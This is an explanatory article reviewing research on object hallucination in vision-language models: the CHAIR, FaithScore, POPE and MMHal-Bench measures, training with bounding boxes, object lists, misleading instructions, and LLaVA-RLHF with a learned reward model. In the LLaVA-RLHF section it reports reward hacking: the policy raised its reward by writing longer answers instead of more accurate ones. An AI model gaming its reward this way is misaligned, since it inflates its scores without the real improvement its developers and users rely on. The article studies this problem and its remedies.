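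Checking the present categories first avoids counting a loose name for a real object as a hallucination, but it may also miss some hallucinations. If a model describes a truck in a photograph that shows only a car, "a truck" could be close enough to "car" to be accepted as a match.

Geigle and colleagues chose the two thresholds so that scores on COCO would match the original CHAIR's. The match is good overall but not exact. When they added both kinds of region data to Llama-3's training, its CHAIR_i for short COCO captions fell from 3.8% to 3.6% by the new method but rose from 4.4% to 5.3% by the old one. A change of less than a point is therefore hard to interpret.

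Neither version of CHAIR registers a wrong colour or number. For these errors the study used a second measure, from Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*. In its original form, a language model first picks out the parts of an answer that describe the image, as opposed to comments or general knowledge. It then splits these parts into minimal statements about objects, colours, counts, relations and other attributes. A second model looks at the image and accepts or rejects each statement. With equal weights,

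FaithScore = statements the image supports ÷ all statements checked

For example, "A brown dog lies on a red sofa" contains five statements: there is a dog, there is a sofa, the dog is brown, the sofa is red, and the dog lies on the sofa. If the sofa in the image is blue, FaithScore is 4/5, or 80%, while CHAIR_i is zero because both objects exist.

Jing and colleagues compared FaithScore with human ratings of answers from LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The correlation was 0.48, against 0.17 for CHAIR, although CHAIR was at a disadvantage because people rated all kinds of errors. FaithScore does not penalise omissions, so Geigle and colleagues also reported the number of statements per caption. To save time and money, Geigle's team used a small open language model to write the statements and the OFA model to check them. FaithScore is also only a rough measure, since OFA judged 82.4% of 1,380 statements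 correctly in Jing and colleagues' tests.

### Results for captions

The table shows CHAIR_i on Objects365, in percent, computed with the embedding method. The short captions have about 10 words and the long ones have 90 to 104.

| Model and caption length | No region data | Grounded captions | Referring expressions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, short | 14.5 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| Phi-3, short | 13.0 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 12.3 |
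| Vicuna, short | 12.4 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.6 |
| Vicuna with resampler, short | 15.8 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3, long | 30.8 | 31.7 | 29.1 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3, long | 27.2 | 25.7 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Vicuna, long | 26.1 | 25.6 | 28.8 | 26.1 |
| Vicuna with resampler, long | 31.5 | 31.3 | 32.8 | 35.1 |

For short captions, the average over the four groups was 13.9% without region data and 13.5% with both kinds. Coverage was between 25% and 30% for every model and changed by little more than a percentage point within any group, so differences in how much the models described were not hiding an improvement or creating a false one. On COCO, the base models' rates were only 3 to 5%, which left little room for improvement, and region data made no clear difference there either.

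Llama-3 is an exception, because its rate on Objects365 fell by two points. Each model's short captions mention about 10,000 objects in total, so a difference of more than about 0.9 points between two models is unlikely to come from the choice of images. However, Llama-3's FaithScore worsened from 88.7% to 88.0%. Of the three groups with the standard projector, Llama-3 had the highest CHAIR_i without region data, but it was level with the other two when trained on both kinds of data. The region data may have made up for a weakness in this base model, especially since the researchers did not tune the training settings for each language model.

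The short captions are a limited test because they name fewer than two of the listed objects on average. Long captions name seven or eight and have about twice the hallucination rate. Geigle and colleagues put these results in an appendix and call the differences "negligible". The average difference is negligible (28.9% without region data and 28.8% with both kinds), but Llama-3 improved by 4.4 points and Vicuna with the resampler got worse by 3.6. Both changes are much too large to come from the choice of images. The study reports no repeated training runs, so it's unclear whether region data helps one design and harms another, or whether two runs of the same recipe would differ by as much.

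### Results for yes/no questions

Geigle and colleagues used the original COCO questions from POPE and two new sets based on Objects365, one about COCO's 80 categories and one about the other 285. They found no consistent improvement, but the effect of referring expressions is consistent when the random and adversarial questions are considered separately. In all twelve comparisons with the base models, covering four groups of models and three question sets, accuracy rose on the adversarial questions and fell on the random ones. The average changes were a gain of 3.1 points and a loss of 3.7 points, respectively.

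The most likely explanation is that referring expressions made the models say "no" more often. This helps when the model is likely to think the absent objects are present, but when they are easy to reject, it mainly makes the model deny objects that are present. Llama-3's accuracy on random questions about the 285 less familiar categories fell from 78.5% to 67.6% with both kinds of region data. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so the model must have missed about 22 more of every hundred present objects, unless it also became worse at rejecting random absent ones.

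Shikra's and Ferret's POPE scores followed a similar pattern. A paper that reported only adversarial accuracy would make region training appear to reduce hallucination reliably. It isn't obvious why training on referring expressions should have this effect, since the expressions always describe something in the image and the correct answer is never "no".

### Asking for boxes in the caption

Training on boxes might help only if the model also writes them when it describes an image. To test this, Geigle and colleagues prompted the eight models trained on grounded captions to give a box for every object they mentioned.

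On Objects365, CHAIR_i fell for all eight models, by 1.1 points on average, and coverage fell by 3.0 points. On COCO, CHAIR_i hardly changed on average, while coverage fell by 6.4 points. FaithScore rose by less than a point on average in both collections.

The Vicuna model trained on both kinds of region data named an average of 1.79 objects in an ordinary Objects365 caption, of which 0.23 were not in the image. When it had to add bounding boxes, it named 1.52, of which 0.18 were not in the image. Adding boxes therefore removed about four real objects from the captions for each invented one.

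Even this small benefit may be due to a change in caption style rather than the boxes. The models had learned to put boxes into captions only from Flickr30k, while their ordinary captions imitated COCO's. Asking for boxes lowered a standard measure of similarity to COCO's human captions by 6 to 14 points.

Three examples from the same Vicuna model show how a box can fail to prevent an error. For one painting, the ordinary caption mentioned a woman, a vase and oranges. The caption with boxes left out the oranges but kept the woman and gave her a box, although there was no woman in the painting. In another image, the model described two elephants in a field. It correctly placed the second elephant's box around an animal, but the animal was a rhinoceros. In the third, the model described a bird eating a "peeled" apple. The box contained the apple, but the apple was not peeled.

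A check for empty boxes would expose only the invented woman. To catch the rhinoceros, the checker has to recognise the animal, which is the task the model failed. Detecting boxes drawn around the wrong object is still a research problem two years later, and *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) proposes one method. *GAVEL* (2026) tests whether models can find the false phrase in a caption, mark the relevant region and explain the error. This is still difficult for current models, and some draw a plausible box but give a partly wrong explanation.

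### Whether "no causal link" follows

Geigle and colleagues found that hallucination barely changed, but they made the stronger claim that there is "no causal link" between better grounding and less hallucination. Their argument rests on how well the models found boxes. When they added grounded captions to referring expressions, Vicuna found the right box for 73.7% of phrases in the RefCOCO test, up from 61.9%. The other groups gained 6 to 12 points. If getting better at finding boxes reduced hallucination, hallucination should have fallen in all four groups. For short captions, the average rate hardly changed. For long captions, the rate fell by 2.7 points for Llama-3 and Vicuna, stayed the same for Phi-3, and rose by 2.3 points for Vicuna with the resampler.

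This is good evidence against a large and general benefit. A model can become much better at predicting bounding boxes and still hallucinate just as many objects. But the test doesn't rule out a small benefit, or one that depends on the model. For Vicuna's short captions, sampling error alone could hide a reduction of up to about 0.8 points.

The group with the resampler also weakens the test, because it never learned to find boxes well. Even with both kinds of region data, it located only 42% of the RefCOCO phrases correctly, compared with 72 to 74% for the other groups. When this group is excluded, the average CHAIR_i falls with region training from 13.3% to 12.5% for short captions and from 28.0% to 26.7% for long ones. Most of the drop comes from Llama-3, so it only weakly supports a benefit, but "no causal link" is too strong a summary of these numbers.

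The region data also left some likely causes of hallucination unchanged. All sixteen models received their images through the same low-resolution encoder. They also learned to write long descriptions from the data GPT-4 generated for LLaVA, and Zhai and colleagues found that this data mentions barely visible objects.

Geigle and colleagues were more cautious in their list of limitations. They had trained on less data and for fewer steps than many other projects, so more region training might still reduce hallucination. They also tried only one image encoder and, apart from reading a limited number of captions, relied on automatic measures. The study supports the narrower conclusion that, at this scale, adding common kinds of region data does not reliably reduce invented objects in captions.

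### Larger models and other region data

In *MM1.5*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) at Apple used a more elaborate training programme and a 3-billion-parameter model with much higher image resolution, adding one category of instruction data at a time. The region data, which came from Ferret's training set and included its questions about absent things, enabled the model to work with boxes but slightly lowered its average scores for general image understanding, reading text in images and knowledge. POPE is one of six tests in the general average, but the comparison does not show its score separately. The results show no sign of a broad benefit from region data at larger scale, but the experiment did not test hallucination in captions.

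*Advancing Fine-Grained Visual Understanding with Multi-Scale Alignment in Multi-Modal Models* (2024) reports a more favourable result with richer data, which link an object's name and coordinates to an image of the object. These data worked better than ordinary data with only names and coordinates, and hallucination on POPE decreased. Referring expressions shifted the yes/no answers in Geigle and colleagues' models, so we cannot conclude from POPE scores alone that the captions also improved.

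More recent models can be good at finding boxes without using them to answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked twelve models for both an answer and the box that supports it. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 answered 70.0% of the questions correctly but found the right box for only 9.8%. The largest Qwen2.5-VL model (72 billion parameters) got 74.8% of the answers and 39.6% of the boxes right when it answered first. When it had to give the box first, it got 75.4% of the boxes right but only 9.6% of the answers. It scored 23.3% on questions about whether a description was correct, far below guessing, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer after writing the box.

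Wu and colleagues then trained models on 23,028 examples in which each reasoning step locates an object and the answer comes last. They report that this greatly reduced the mismatch between answers and boxes. The coordinates come early enough to influence the answer, as in Shikra's experiment with artificial scenes but unlike the boxes in Geigle and colleagues' captions.

The clearest contrary result comes from *Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs* (Ranasinghe, Shukla and colleagues, 2024), which trained a LLaVA-style model to give an object's position, describe what is at a given position, and say when the object named in a question is absent. On questions about whether objects were present in images whose object categories do not occur in COCO, LLaVA was right 53.8% of the time and the new model 75.2%. Shikra, which was trained on region data but not to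 say when an object is absent, scored 58.7%.

The "no such object" answers may account for much of the gain. On general questions about images, training on positions raised accuracy from 44.7% to 45.2%, and adding those answers raised it to 46.9%. Ranasinghe and colleagues did not make the same step-by-step comparison for hallucination or count invented objects in free captions.

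## Training models to list present and absent objects

In the experiment by Geigle and colleagues, training on boxes as a separate task did little to make captions more reliable. Kaul and colleagues, who built the THRONE benchmark, got a large improvement from the same kind of annotation by having their models write a list before every training answer. The list gave the objects in the image and their rough positions, followed by six objects that were not there.

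### How the lists are made

Kaul and colleagues put a list in front of every sample in LLaVA's instruction data and left the rest of the data unchanged. A program made the lists from COCO's boxes:

1. It sorts the boxes by area, with the largest first.
2. For each box, it writes the object's name and the position of the box's centre on a 3×3 grid, in words such as "bottom left". It includes at most three objects of the same category, so that the list doesn't get too long for the model.
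3. It adds six categories that the image does not contain and marks each one "absent".

For the kitchen photograph from the CHAIR example, the list might read:

> dining table: bottom centre; person: centre; refrigerator: top left; oven: middle right; chair: bottom left; bowl: centre; cup: middle right; spoon: bottom centre; knife: absent; fork: absent; bottle: absent; sink: absent; microwave: absent; vase: absent

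After the list comes the original sample, such as a request for a detailed description and GPT-4's answer.

The program favours absent categories that often accompany the present ones. It gives each absent category c a score:

s(c) = Σ_k N(k, c) ÷ N(k)

The sum runs over the categories k that are present. N(k, c) is how often c appears with k in the annotations, and N(k) is the total of these counts over all absent categories. The probability of drawing c is proportional to s(c)¹⁰. If "fork" scores 20% higher than "vase", the program is about six times as likely to pick it first, and if it scores twice as high, about a thousand times as likely. The six absent objects are therefore usually the ones that most often appear with the objects present, much like those in POPE's adversarial questions. The aim was to make the model check for individual objects instead of guessing from the type of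 scene.

### Results on LLaVA-1.5

Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with these lists. For about 33,000 of the 81,000 training images, they took the objects from Visual Genome instead of COCO, whose object names are less varied. The model then described THRONE's 5,000 COCO images, once directly and once after writing a list.

In the table, precision is the share of objects mentioned in the descriptions that are in the images. Precision and coverage are averages over COCO's 80 categories, so rare objects such as toasters count as much as common ones such as people. The last three columns show results on POPE's yes/no questions.

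| LLaVA-1.5 | Precision | Coverage | POPE precision | POPE recall | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9 | 56.4 | 81.9 | 90.8 | 86.1 |
| Trained with lists, answers directly | 79.3 | 76.1 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| Trained with lists, writes a list first | 86.1 | 77.0 | 89.8 | 83.7 | 86.7 |

Training with lists reduced the share of wrong mentions from 30% to 21%, and having the model write a list first reduced it to 14%. Coverage rose by about 20 points in both cases, so the model did not improve by saying less. Lists based on COCO's annotations alone worked about as well, with a precision of 87.2 and a coverage of 76.6 when the model wrote a list first.

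F1 on POPE barely changed because the model said "yes" to fewer absent objects but missed more present ones. The precision and recall figures imply that it said "yes" to about 20% of the absent objects after ordinary training, 17% after training with lists, and 10% when it also wrote a list first. The share of present objects it missed rose from 9% to 14% and then to 16%. On POPE-C, which asks about every category in every image, writing a list first raised F1 from 69.7 to 73.7.

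LLaVA-1.5 had a lot of room for improvement on this test. Its predecessor, LLaVA-1.3, had a precision of 79.9 and a coverage of 65.3 without any lists, so training LLaVA-1.5 with lists brought its precision back only to about that level. LLaVA-1.5's weakness seems to be specific to COCO. When Kaul and colleagues ran THRONE on Objects365 images, LLaVA-1.5 had a slightly higher precision than LLaVA-1.3 (53.9 against 52.6). Its main THRONE score ranked second of eleven models on Objects365 but only ninth on COCO. They tested the list-trained models only on COCO, so the gain could be smaller on images where ordinary LLaVA-1.5 does comparatively well.

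Writing a list first also makes answers slower, because the lists can be long.

### What the absent objects contribute

Kaul and colleagues used LLaVA-1.3 to test whether the lists need absent objects. All versions trained with lists also wrote a list before answering.

| Lists for LLaVA-1.3 | Precision | Coverage | POPE precision | POPE recall | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 98.4 | 73.0 |
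| COCO, present objects only | 82.4 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 95.2 | 77.1 |
| COCO, present and absent | 83.2 | 68.8 | 73.2 | 88.2 | 80.0 |
| COCO and Visual Genome, present only | 85.8 | 60.4 | 66.0 | 95.3 | 78.0 |
| COCO and Visual Genome, present and absent | 86.2 | 67.0 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

Listing only present objects raised the precision of the descriptions by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and adding absent objects raised it by less than a point more. With Visual Genome's annotations, adding absent objects also raised coverage from 60.4 to 67.0. It isn't clear why, since it made no such difference with COCO's annotations.

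Their effect on yes/no questions was much larger. Without lists, LLaVA-1.3 said "yes" to about 71% of the absent objects in POPE. With lists from both datasets, this fell to 49% when the lists contained only present objects and to 17% when they also contained absent ones. The model again missed more of the objects that were there, including about half of those in POPE-C, where its recall fell from 99.2 to 50.4. LLaVA-1.5's recall on the same test hardly changed (from 85.7 to 86.1).

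A model can thus learn to say "no" much more often without a comparable improvement in what it writes unprompted.

### Why lists may have worked where boxes did not

Several differences between the two studies could explain why Kaul and colleagues found a large improvement and Geigle and colleagues found almost none.

Referring expressions always describe something in the image, so they provide no negative examples. This difference is unlikely to explain the better descriptions, because lists of present objects provided most of the gain in precision in the LLaVA-1.3 results. Geigle and colleagues' models had also practiced saying "no" on the yes/no questions in their base mix.

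Longer descriptions don't explain much either. In the box study, even the long captions did not improve on COCO images, where their average CHAIR_i was 21.3% without region data and 21.5% with both kinds. Kaul and colleagues do not report how long the descriptions became after training with lists. Extra length might account for some of the increase in coverage, but it is unlikely to account for the higher precision, because longer descriptions usually contain a larger share of errors.

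The match between the training data and the test is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most of the lists named COCO's 80 categories in COCO photographs, and THRONE checks descriptions of other COCO photographs for the same categories. A model could therefore score better by learning which objects COCO's annotators label and what they call them, without becoming more faithful to images in general. Familiar photographs alone are not enough to explain the gain, because half of the referring expressions in the box study also came from COCO images. But those expressions were free phrases, such as "the man on the left", and did not train the models on the 80 category names.

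The best-fitting explanation is that the lists were attached to the answers. In the box study, most of the box exercises and the descriptions were separate training samples, so a model could improve at one without changing how it did the other. When a list comes before each answer, the model learns to write a description that agrees with the list. The list includes the small or hidden objects that Zhai and colleagues blamed for hallucination in LLaVA's data. The model may still have to guess these objects when it writes the list, but it no longer has to learn to guess them while writing the description.

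The list also comes before the description, unlike the boxes in Geigle and colleagues' captions, which followed the object names. This order would explain why precision rose from 79.3 to 86.1 when LLaVA-1.5 wrote a list first. It doesn't fully explain the rise from 69.9 to 79.3, when the model had trained with lists but did not write one. Practice at naming everything in an image may have helped, or the model may have learned COCO's labels.

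LLaVA-1.5 also takes larger images than Geigle and colleagues' models, and its training updates the whole language model instead of small adapters.

To separate these explanations, one could start from a single model and train it in four ways, using the same images and annotations:

- on the ordinary instruction data
- on the same data with the lists added as separate samples
- with a list of present objects attached to every answer
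- with absent objects added to the attached lists

Each version would then write fixed-length descriptions of images from COCO and Objects365, with and without writing a list first. If separate lists worked as well as attached ones, attaching them would not explain the gain. If the gain disappeared for the 285 Objects365 categories that COCO lacks, the models would mainly have learned COCO's labels.

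Another useful experiment would be to train a version without the grid positions. Kaul and colleagues' ablations vary the annotations, the absent objects and whether the model writes a list before answering, but not the positions. Their results therefore don't show that knowing where an object is makes any difference, and naming the objects may be enough.

### LRV-Instruction: questions with false details

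In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier dataset, LRV-Instruction, to teach models to answer "no". They observed that most instruction data asked only about things in the image, and that models trained on it tended to answer "yes" to any question. They used GPT-4 to write the dataset's instructions, about 400,000 in total, many of which contain false details.

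GPT-4 did not see the images. For most of them, it worked from Visual Genome's annotations, which typically describe 21 regions per image and give a box for each. It wrote three kinds of misleading instructions:

- **Absent things.** The instruction mentions an object or activity that is not in the image, such as a hot-air balloon.
- **Wrong attributes.** The object is real but the description is false. In one example, the woman is in the picture but is not wearing the blue pants and pink shirt that the instruction mentions.
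- **Wrong facts.** These mostly concern charts and news photographs. For a chart of COVID-19 cases in Japan, the question was whether it showed influenza cases in France.

GPT-4 also explained why each instruction about an absent object or a wrong attribute did not fit the image, and these explanations became the training answers. The trained model thus learned to correct the mistake as well as to say "no". Ten annotators checked 500 samples and found 85% of the answers acceptable, so the data was of moderate quality.

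Fuxiao Liu and colleagues then trained mPLUG-Owl, an open 7-billion-parameter model, with LRV-Instruction in place of LLaVA's data. On MME, a general benchmark, its accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on questions with the answer "no" and from 62% to 69% on questions with the answer "yes". A model that had only become more likely to answer "no" would have got worse at the "yes" questions.

Fuxiao Liu and colleagues varied the ratio of true to misleading instructions in the training data. Accuracy on true instructions was 95% with two true instructions for every misleading one, 87% with the opposite ratio, and 10% after training on misleading instructions alone. Accuracy on misleading instructions rose as their share of the training data increased, and Liu and colleagues concluded that an even mix was best.

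Wrong attributes and facts were harder to detect than absent objects. On GPT-4's 0-to-10 accuracy ratings, the trained model scored 8.9 for instructions about absent things, 6.5 for wrong attributes and 6.3 for wrong facts, while the original mPLUG-Owl scored 4.2, 2.5 and 2.6. These ratings may be biased towards the trained model because GPT-4 also wrote its training data, but three human experts who rated a smaller sample also put that model first.

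The trained model had a slightly lower F1 than LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER's questions about whether objects exist (0.81 against 0.83), but a higher F1 on questions about attributes (0.70 against 0.64) and relations (0.69 against 0.65). On HallusionBench, a harder set of yes/no questions, it correctly answered 47% of the questions whose answer was "no", compared with 15% for LLaVA-1.5. Guessing would be expected to get 50% of these right.

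### Short answers as another explanation

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, presents the misleading instructions as a remedy for models that always say "yes". *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) also names them as a key reason why the dataset reduces hallucination. The experiment with different mixes supports this for yes/no questions. Their effect on free descriptions is less clear, because LRV-Instruction also teaches models to write less, which could itself reduce hallucination. Fuxiao Liu and colleagues limited its answers to 30 words because they suspected long machine-written answers contained invented details.

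Kaul and colleagues' results show the effect. When asked to describe an image in detail, the model trained on LRV-Instruction wrote a median of 103 characters, while most of the other models wrote about 500.

| Model | Median length in characters | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 555 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| LRV-Instruction | 103 | 78.4 | 58.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 532 | 79.9 | 65.3 |

The LRV-Instruction model had higher precision than mPLUG-Owl but covered less of the image. LLaVA-1.3 wrote five times as much and was slightly better on both measures, although its training data had no such misleading instructions. These models differ in other ways, including their image encoders, so the comparison doesn't prove that the misleading instructions were useless. But it gives no sign that they made free descriptions more faithful, beyond the effect expected from shorter answers.

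Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, reduced invented objects without deliberately including absent objects in the training data. They instructed OpenAI's language models to write questions and answers using only what COCO's human captions stated. They then trained one copy of a small InstructBLIP model on this data and another on LLaVA's, and asked each what objects were in the image. With their data, 9% of the answers contained an absent object, compared with 76% with LLaVA's. Coverage was also higher, at 32% against 21%.

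Answer length also complicates this comparison. The training answers averaged 5.4 words in the caption-based data and 60.7 in LLaVA's. If the models imitated these lengths, the shorter answers had fewer chances to contain errors. The higher coverage with caption-based data is more convincing, because shorter answers would normally lower coverage. This result fits the view that training answers should mention only what is easy to see, as human captions mostly do.

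### ViHallu: questions about a model's own mistakes

Kaul and colleagues chose absent objects from statistics about a dataset, and Fuxiao Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 invent them. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *See Different, Think Better*, took them from the mistakes of the model that they wanted to improve. Their method, ViHallu, produces questions in four steps:

1. The model writes a detailed description of an image, which may contain hallucinations.
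2. An object detector produces tags for the objects in the image, including any that the description left out.
3. A language model writes seven questions based on the description and the tags. If the description mentions trees that are not there, one question might be "Are there trees in the field?"
4. A stronger vision-language model answers the questions from the image. Three other models check each answer, and Dai and colleagues keep it only if at least two of them accept it.

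The last step removed about 20% of the answers.

ViHallu also creates altered copies of the images. A language model changes one detail in a caption, for example by moving a herd of zebras from a field of grass to a sandy desert. An image generator produces the new scene while keeping the outlines of the original. Some questions apply to both pictures but have different answers, so a model that relies on which things usually appear together will get some of them wrong. The dataset has 1,719 original images, 5,051 altered ones and about 50,000 questions and answers.

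The gains were modest. LLaVA-1.5's average F1 on POPE rose from 86.0 to 87.5. Qwen2-VL, a newer and stronger model, improved only from 88.4 to 88.6, and its accuracy on the adversarial questions fell from 87.3% to 86.9%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 70% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 51% to 48% for Qwen2-VL. That benchmark has only 96 questions, so these are differences of three or four answers and could be chance.

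Qwen2-VL improved much more on LLaVA-Bench, from 69.6 to 84.0, but that test measures general answer quality and has only 60 questions. Dai and colleagues did not count invented objects in free descriptions or train a version without the object tags. It's therefore unknown whether the gains come from the tags or from the altered images and the stronger model's answers.

### Factual anchors

*Grounded Visual Factualization* (Morbiato, Romano and Persona, 2025) proposes attaching short, structured facts to each training question. For a picture of two apples, the fact might be "COUNT=2". The training data would also include a misleading question, such as whether there are three apples, with the answer that there are only two. The facts can cover colours, positions, sizes and written text as well as objects.

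The results can't be used as evidence because the paper's introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results", and the citation for the main benchmark leads to an unrelated paper on answering questions from text and tables.

The method also has a technical gap. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L_CE + λ Σ_k γ_k I_k

L_CE is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. I_k is 1 if the model's finished answer contradicts fact k and 0 otherwise, γ_k weights that kind of error by its seriousness, and λ scales the whole penalty. Ordinary training adjusts a model by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. Such a change almost never turns a contradiction into a correct statement, so I_k stays the same and the penalty doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights. Morbiato and colleagues do not explain how they would solve this. Reinforcement learning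 can use such a score because it only needs to make high-scoring answers more likely.

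## LLaVA-RLHF: a reward model trained on human judgements of hallucination

The models described so far learned by imitating training answers. In 2023, Zhiqing Sun, Sheng Shen and colleagues argued, like Zhai and colleagues, that imitation teaches a model to guess, because whoever writes the answers doesn't know what the model can make out in the image. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, they also trained a model on people's comparisons of its answers. They presented the result, LLaVA-RLHF, as the first vision-language model trained with RLHF.

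### Stage one: better instruction data

Sun's team first improved LLaVA's instruction data. They kept 98,000 of its GPT-4-written conversations and added three sets based on human annotations: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and 23,000 grounded captions from Flickr30k. They set aside another 60,000 conversations for the later stages.

Supervised training on this mixture produced LLaVA-SFT+ in two sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model takes 256 by 256 pixel images, and the 13-billion-parameter model takes 336 by 336.

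### Stage two: 10,000 comparisons and a reward model

LLaVA-SFT+ generated new versions of the last answer in 10,000 of the reserved conversations, with some randomness so that the versions differed. Crowdworkers then compared two answers at a time. Collecting the comparisons cost about $3,000, or 30 cents per comparison.

Under the instructions, workers had to "opt for the more honest response" if one answer contained more hallucinations than the other. They considered helpfulness only if the answers tied on hallucinations.

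Workers also saw examples with explanations, and one of the three printed in the paper contradicts itself. The first of two answers about a sleeping cat is labelled as preferred, but according to the explanation, that answer misplaces the cat's paws and the second one matches the image. This may be only a misprint, but if the workers saw the same text, they were taught the opposite of the rule.

The reward model has the same architecture as LLaVA and starts from the weights of LLaVA-SFT+. Instead of predicting the next word, it turns its output at the last token into a single number, the score of the whole answer. Training minimises this loss for each pair:

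L = −log σ(r(I, x, y₁) − r(I, x, y₀))

I is the image, x is the conversation up to that point, y₁ is the answer the worker preferred and y₀ is the other one. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts the difference between the scores into a probability that y₁ is the better answer.

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.2 and the other one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the worker's choice is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training therefore raises the score of the answer the worker chose relative to the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

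The loss also doesn't record why an answer won, so it treats a pair the same way whether the worker rejected an answer for inventing an umbrella or for being less helpful. If the winning answers also tend to be longer, the reward model can learn to favor longer answers. Sun and colleagues considered a separate reward model for honesty but left it for later work.

### Stage three: reinforcement learning

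In the last stage, the model writes answers and learns from the reward model's scores. The model in training is called the policy, and its objective is to maximise

E[r(I, x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

E is the average over images, prompts and the answers y that the policy generates. π is the policy's probability distribution over answers, and π₀ is that of LLaVA-SFT+, the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. For a sampled answer, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀ estimates this divergence. The constant β, here 0.1, determines how much the divergence reduces the score. If the policy is 20 times as likely as LLaVA-SFT+ to generate a certain answer, the logarithm is about 3 and the deduction 0.3, so a score of 1.2 becomes 0.9.

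The reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The penalty offers less protection against ordinary hallucinations. If LLaVA-SFT+ already assigned a high probability to a detail, including that detail adds almost nothing to the penalty, whether or not it is true.

Sun and colleagues maximised the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO). A second network, the value model, predicts the reward. PPO makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the actual reward exceeds this prediction and less likely if it falls short, and it limits the size of each change so that one batch cannot distort the policy. The prompts were the first questions from 50,000 reserved LLaVA conversations, 12,000 A-OKVQA questions and 10,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2. Sun and colleagues left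 out the later turns of the conversations because these could already contain hallucinations. Training took about 500 steps.

### Reward for longer answers

In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's answers. It had started as a copy of LLaVA-SFT+, the model whose mistakes it was supposed to detect, so it probably had the same weaknesses, such as being unable to identify whether there was a cup on the table when LLaVA-SFT+ couldn't.

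According to Sun and colleagues, the policy still raised its score another way, by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. This is reward hacking, where the score goes up without the improvement it is supposed to measure. Longer answers are an especially bad result here because every additional sentence is another chance to invent something. The paper gives no answer lengths, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

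Developers of text-only models often respond by collecting fresh comparisons of the policy's latest answers. Sun's team rejected this as too expensive and doubted that more comparisons would make the reward model much better at telling good answers from bad ones.

### Showing the reward model the facts

Their alternative, Fact-RLHF, gives the reward model text that describes the image. For COCO photographs, the text is five human-written captions, and for A-OKVQA questions, it is three written explanations of the correct answer. The reward model receives this text during training and when it scores the policy's answers. The policy never receives it, so it still has to answer from the image.

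If an answer mentions a man with an umbrella and none of the five captions does, the captions give the reward model evidence that the detail may be hallucinated, however well the model can interpret the image. This evidence is weak because human captions leave out many real objects. A true background detail can therefore look invented, and the captions are unlikely to contradict an invented clock on the wall.

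Fact-RLHF also adds three terms that a program can calculate without a reward model:

- **Known answers.** A correct answer to a yes/no or multiple-choice question earns 2 points and a wrong one earns nothing. The paper calls this a correctness penalty, although it works as a bonus.
- **Length.** The program divides the number of tokens by 896, the maximum, and multiplies the result by −10 for general questions and −40 for detailed descriptions.
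- **Unfinished answers.** These lose 8 points.

A 200-token answer thus loses 2.2 points on a general question and 8.9 as a detailed description. On a complex reasoning question, the same answer gains about 0.6 points because the factor is +2.5. Fact-RLHF therefore discourages long answers when the model would be listing an image's contents, but mildly encourages them for explanations.

### MMHal-Bench

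To test LLaVA-RLHF, Sun and colleagues wrote MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions about images from OpenImages. It has twelve questions of each of eight types, including attributes, counting, spatial relations, detailed description and things that are not in the image. For example, one question asks whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when there is no jam.

A text-only GPT-4 grades each answer without seeing the image. It receives a list of the image's contents and an answer written by a person, and it gives a rating from 0 to 6:

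| | Not informative | Somewhat informative | Very informative | Very informative, with good analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With hallucination | 0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| Without hallucination | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The benchmark reports the average rating and the share of answers with a hallucination. For two of the models, GPT-4's judgements of whether an answer contained one matched people's in 94% of cases. *Measuring the Measurers* (2024), a study of hallucination benchmarks, found that using an outside AI judge makes results slightly less repeatable.

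The average score combines informativeness and hallucination, so a hallucinating answer can rise from 0 to 2 by becoming more informative while keeping its invented detail. Sun's team also designed the questions to make the original 13-billion-parameter LLaVA hallucinate, so that model is bound to score badly and almost any change to it will look like progress.

### How much came from data and how much from feedback

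The abstract reports an improvement of 60% on MMHal-Bench "over other baselines". The experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model help separate the sources of a gain of this size. LLaVA-Bench scores general answer quality relative to a text-only GPT-4.

| Instruction data | Feedback | Reward model | MMHal-Bench | POPE F1 | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's | None | – | 1.3 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
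| LLaVA's | Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.4 | 78.2 | 85.4 |
| Improved | None | – | 1.8 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| Improved | Plain RLHF | 7B | 1.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 |
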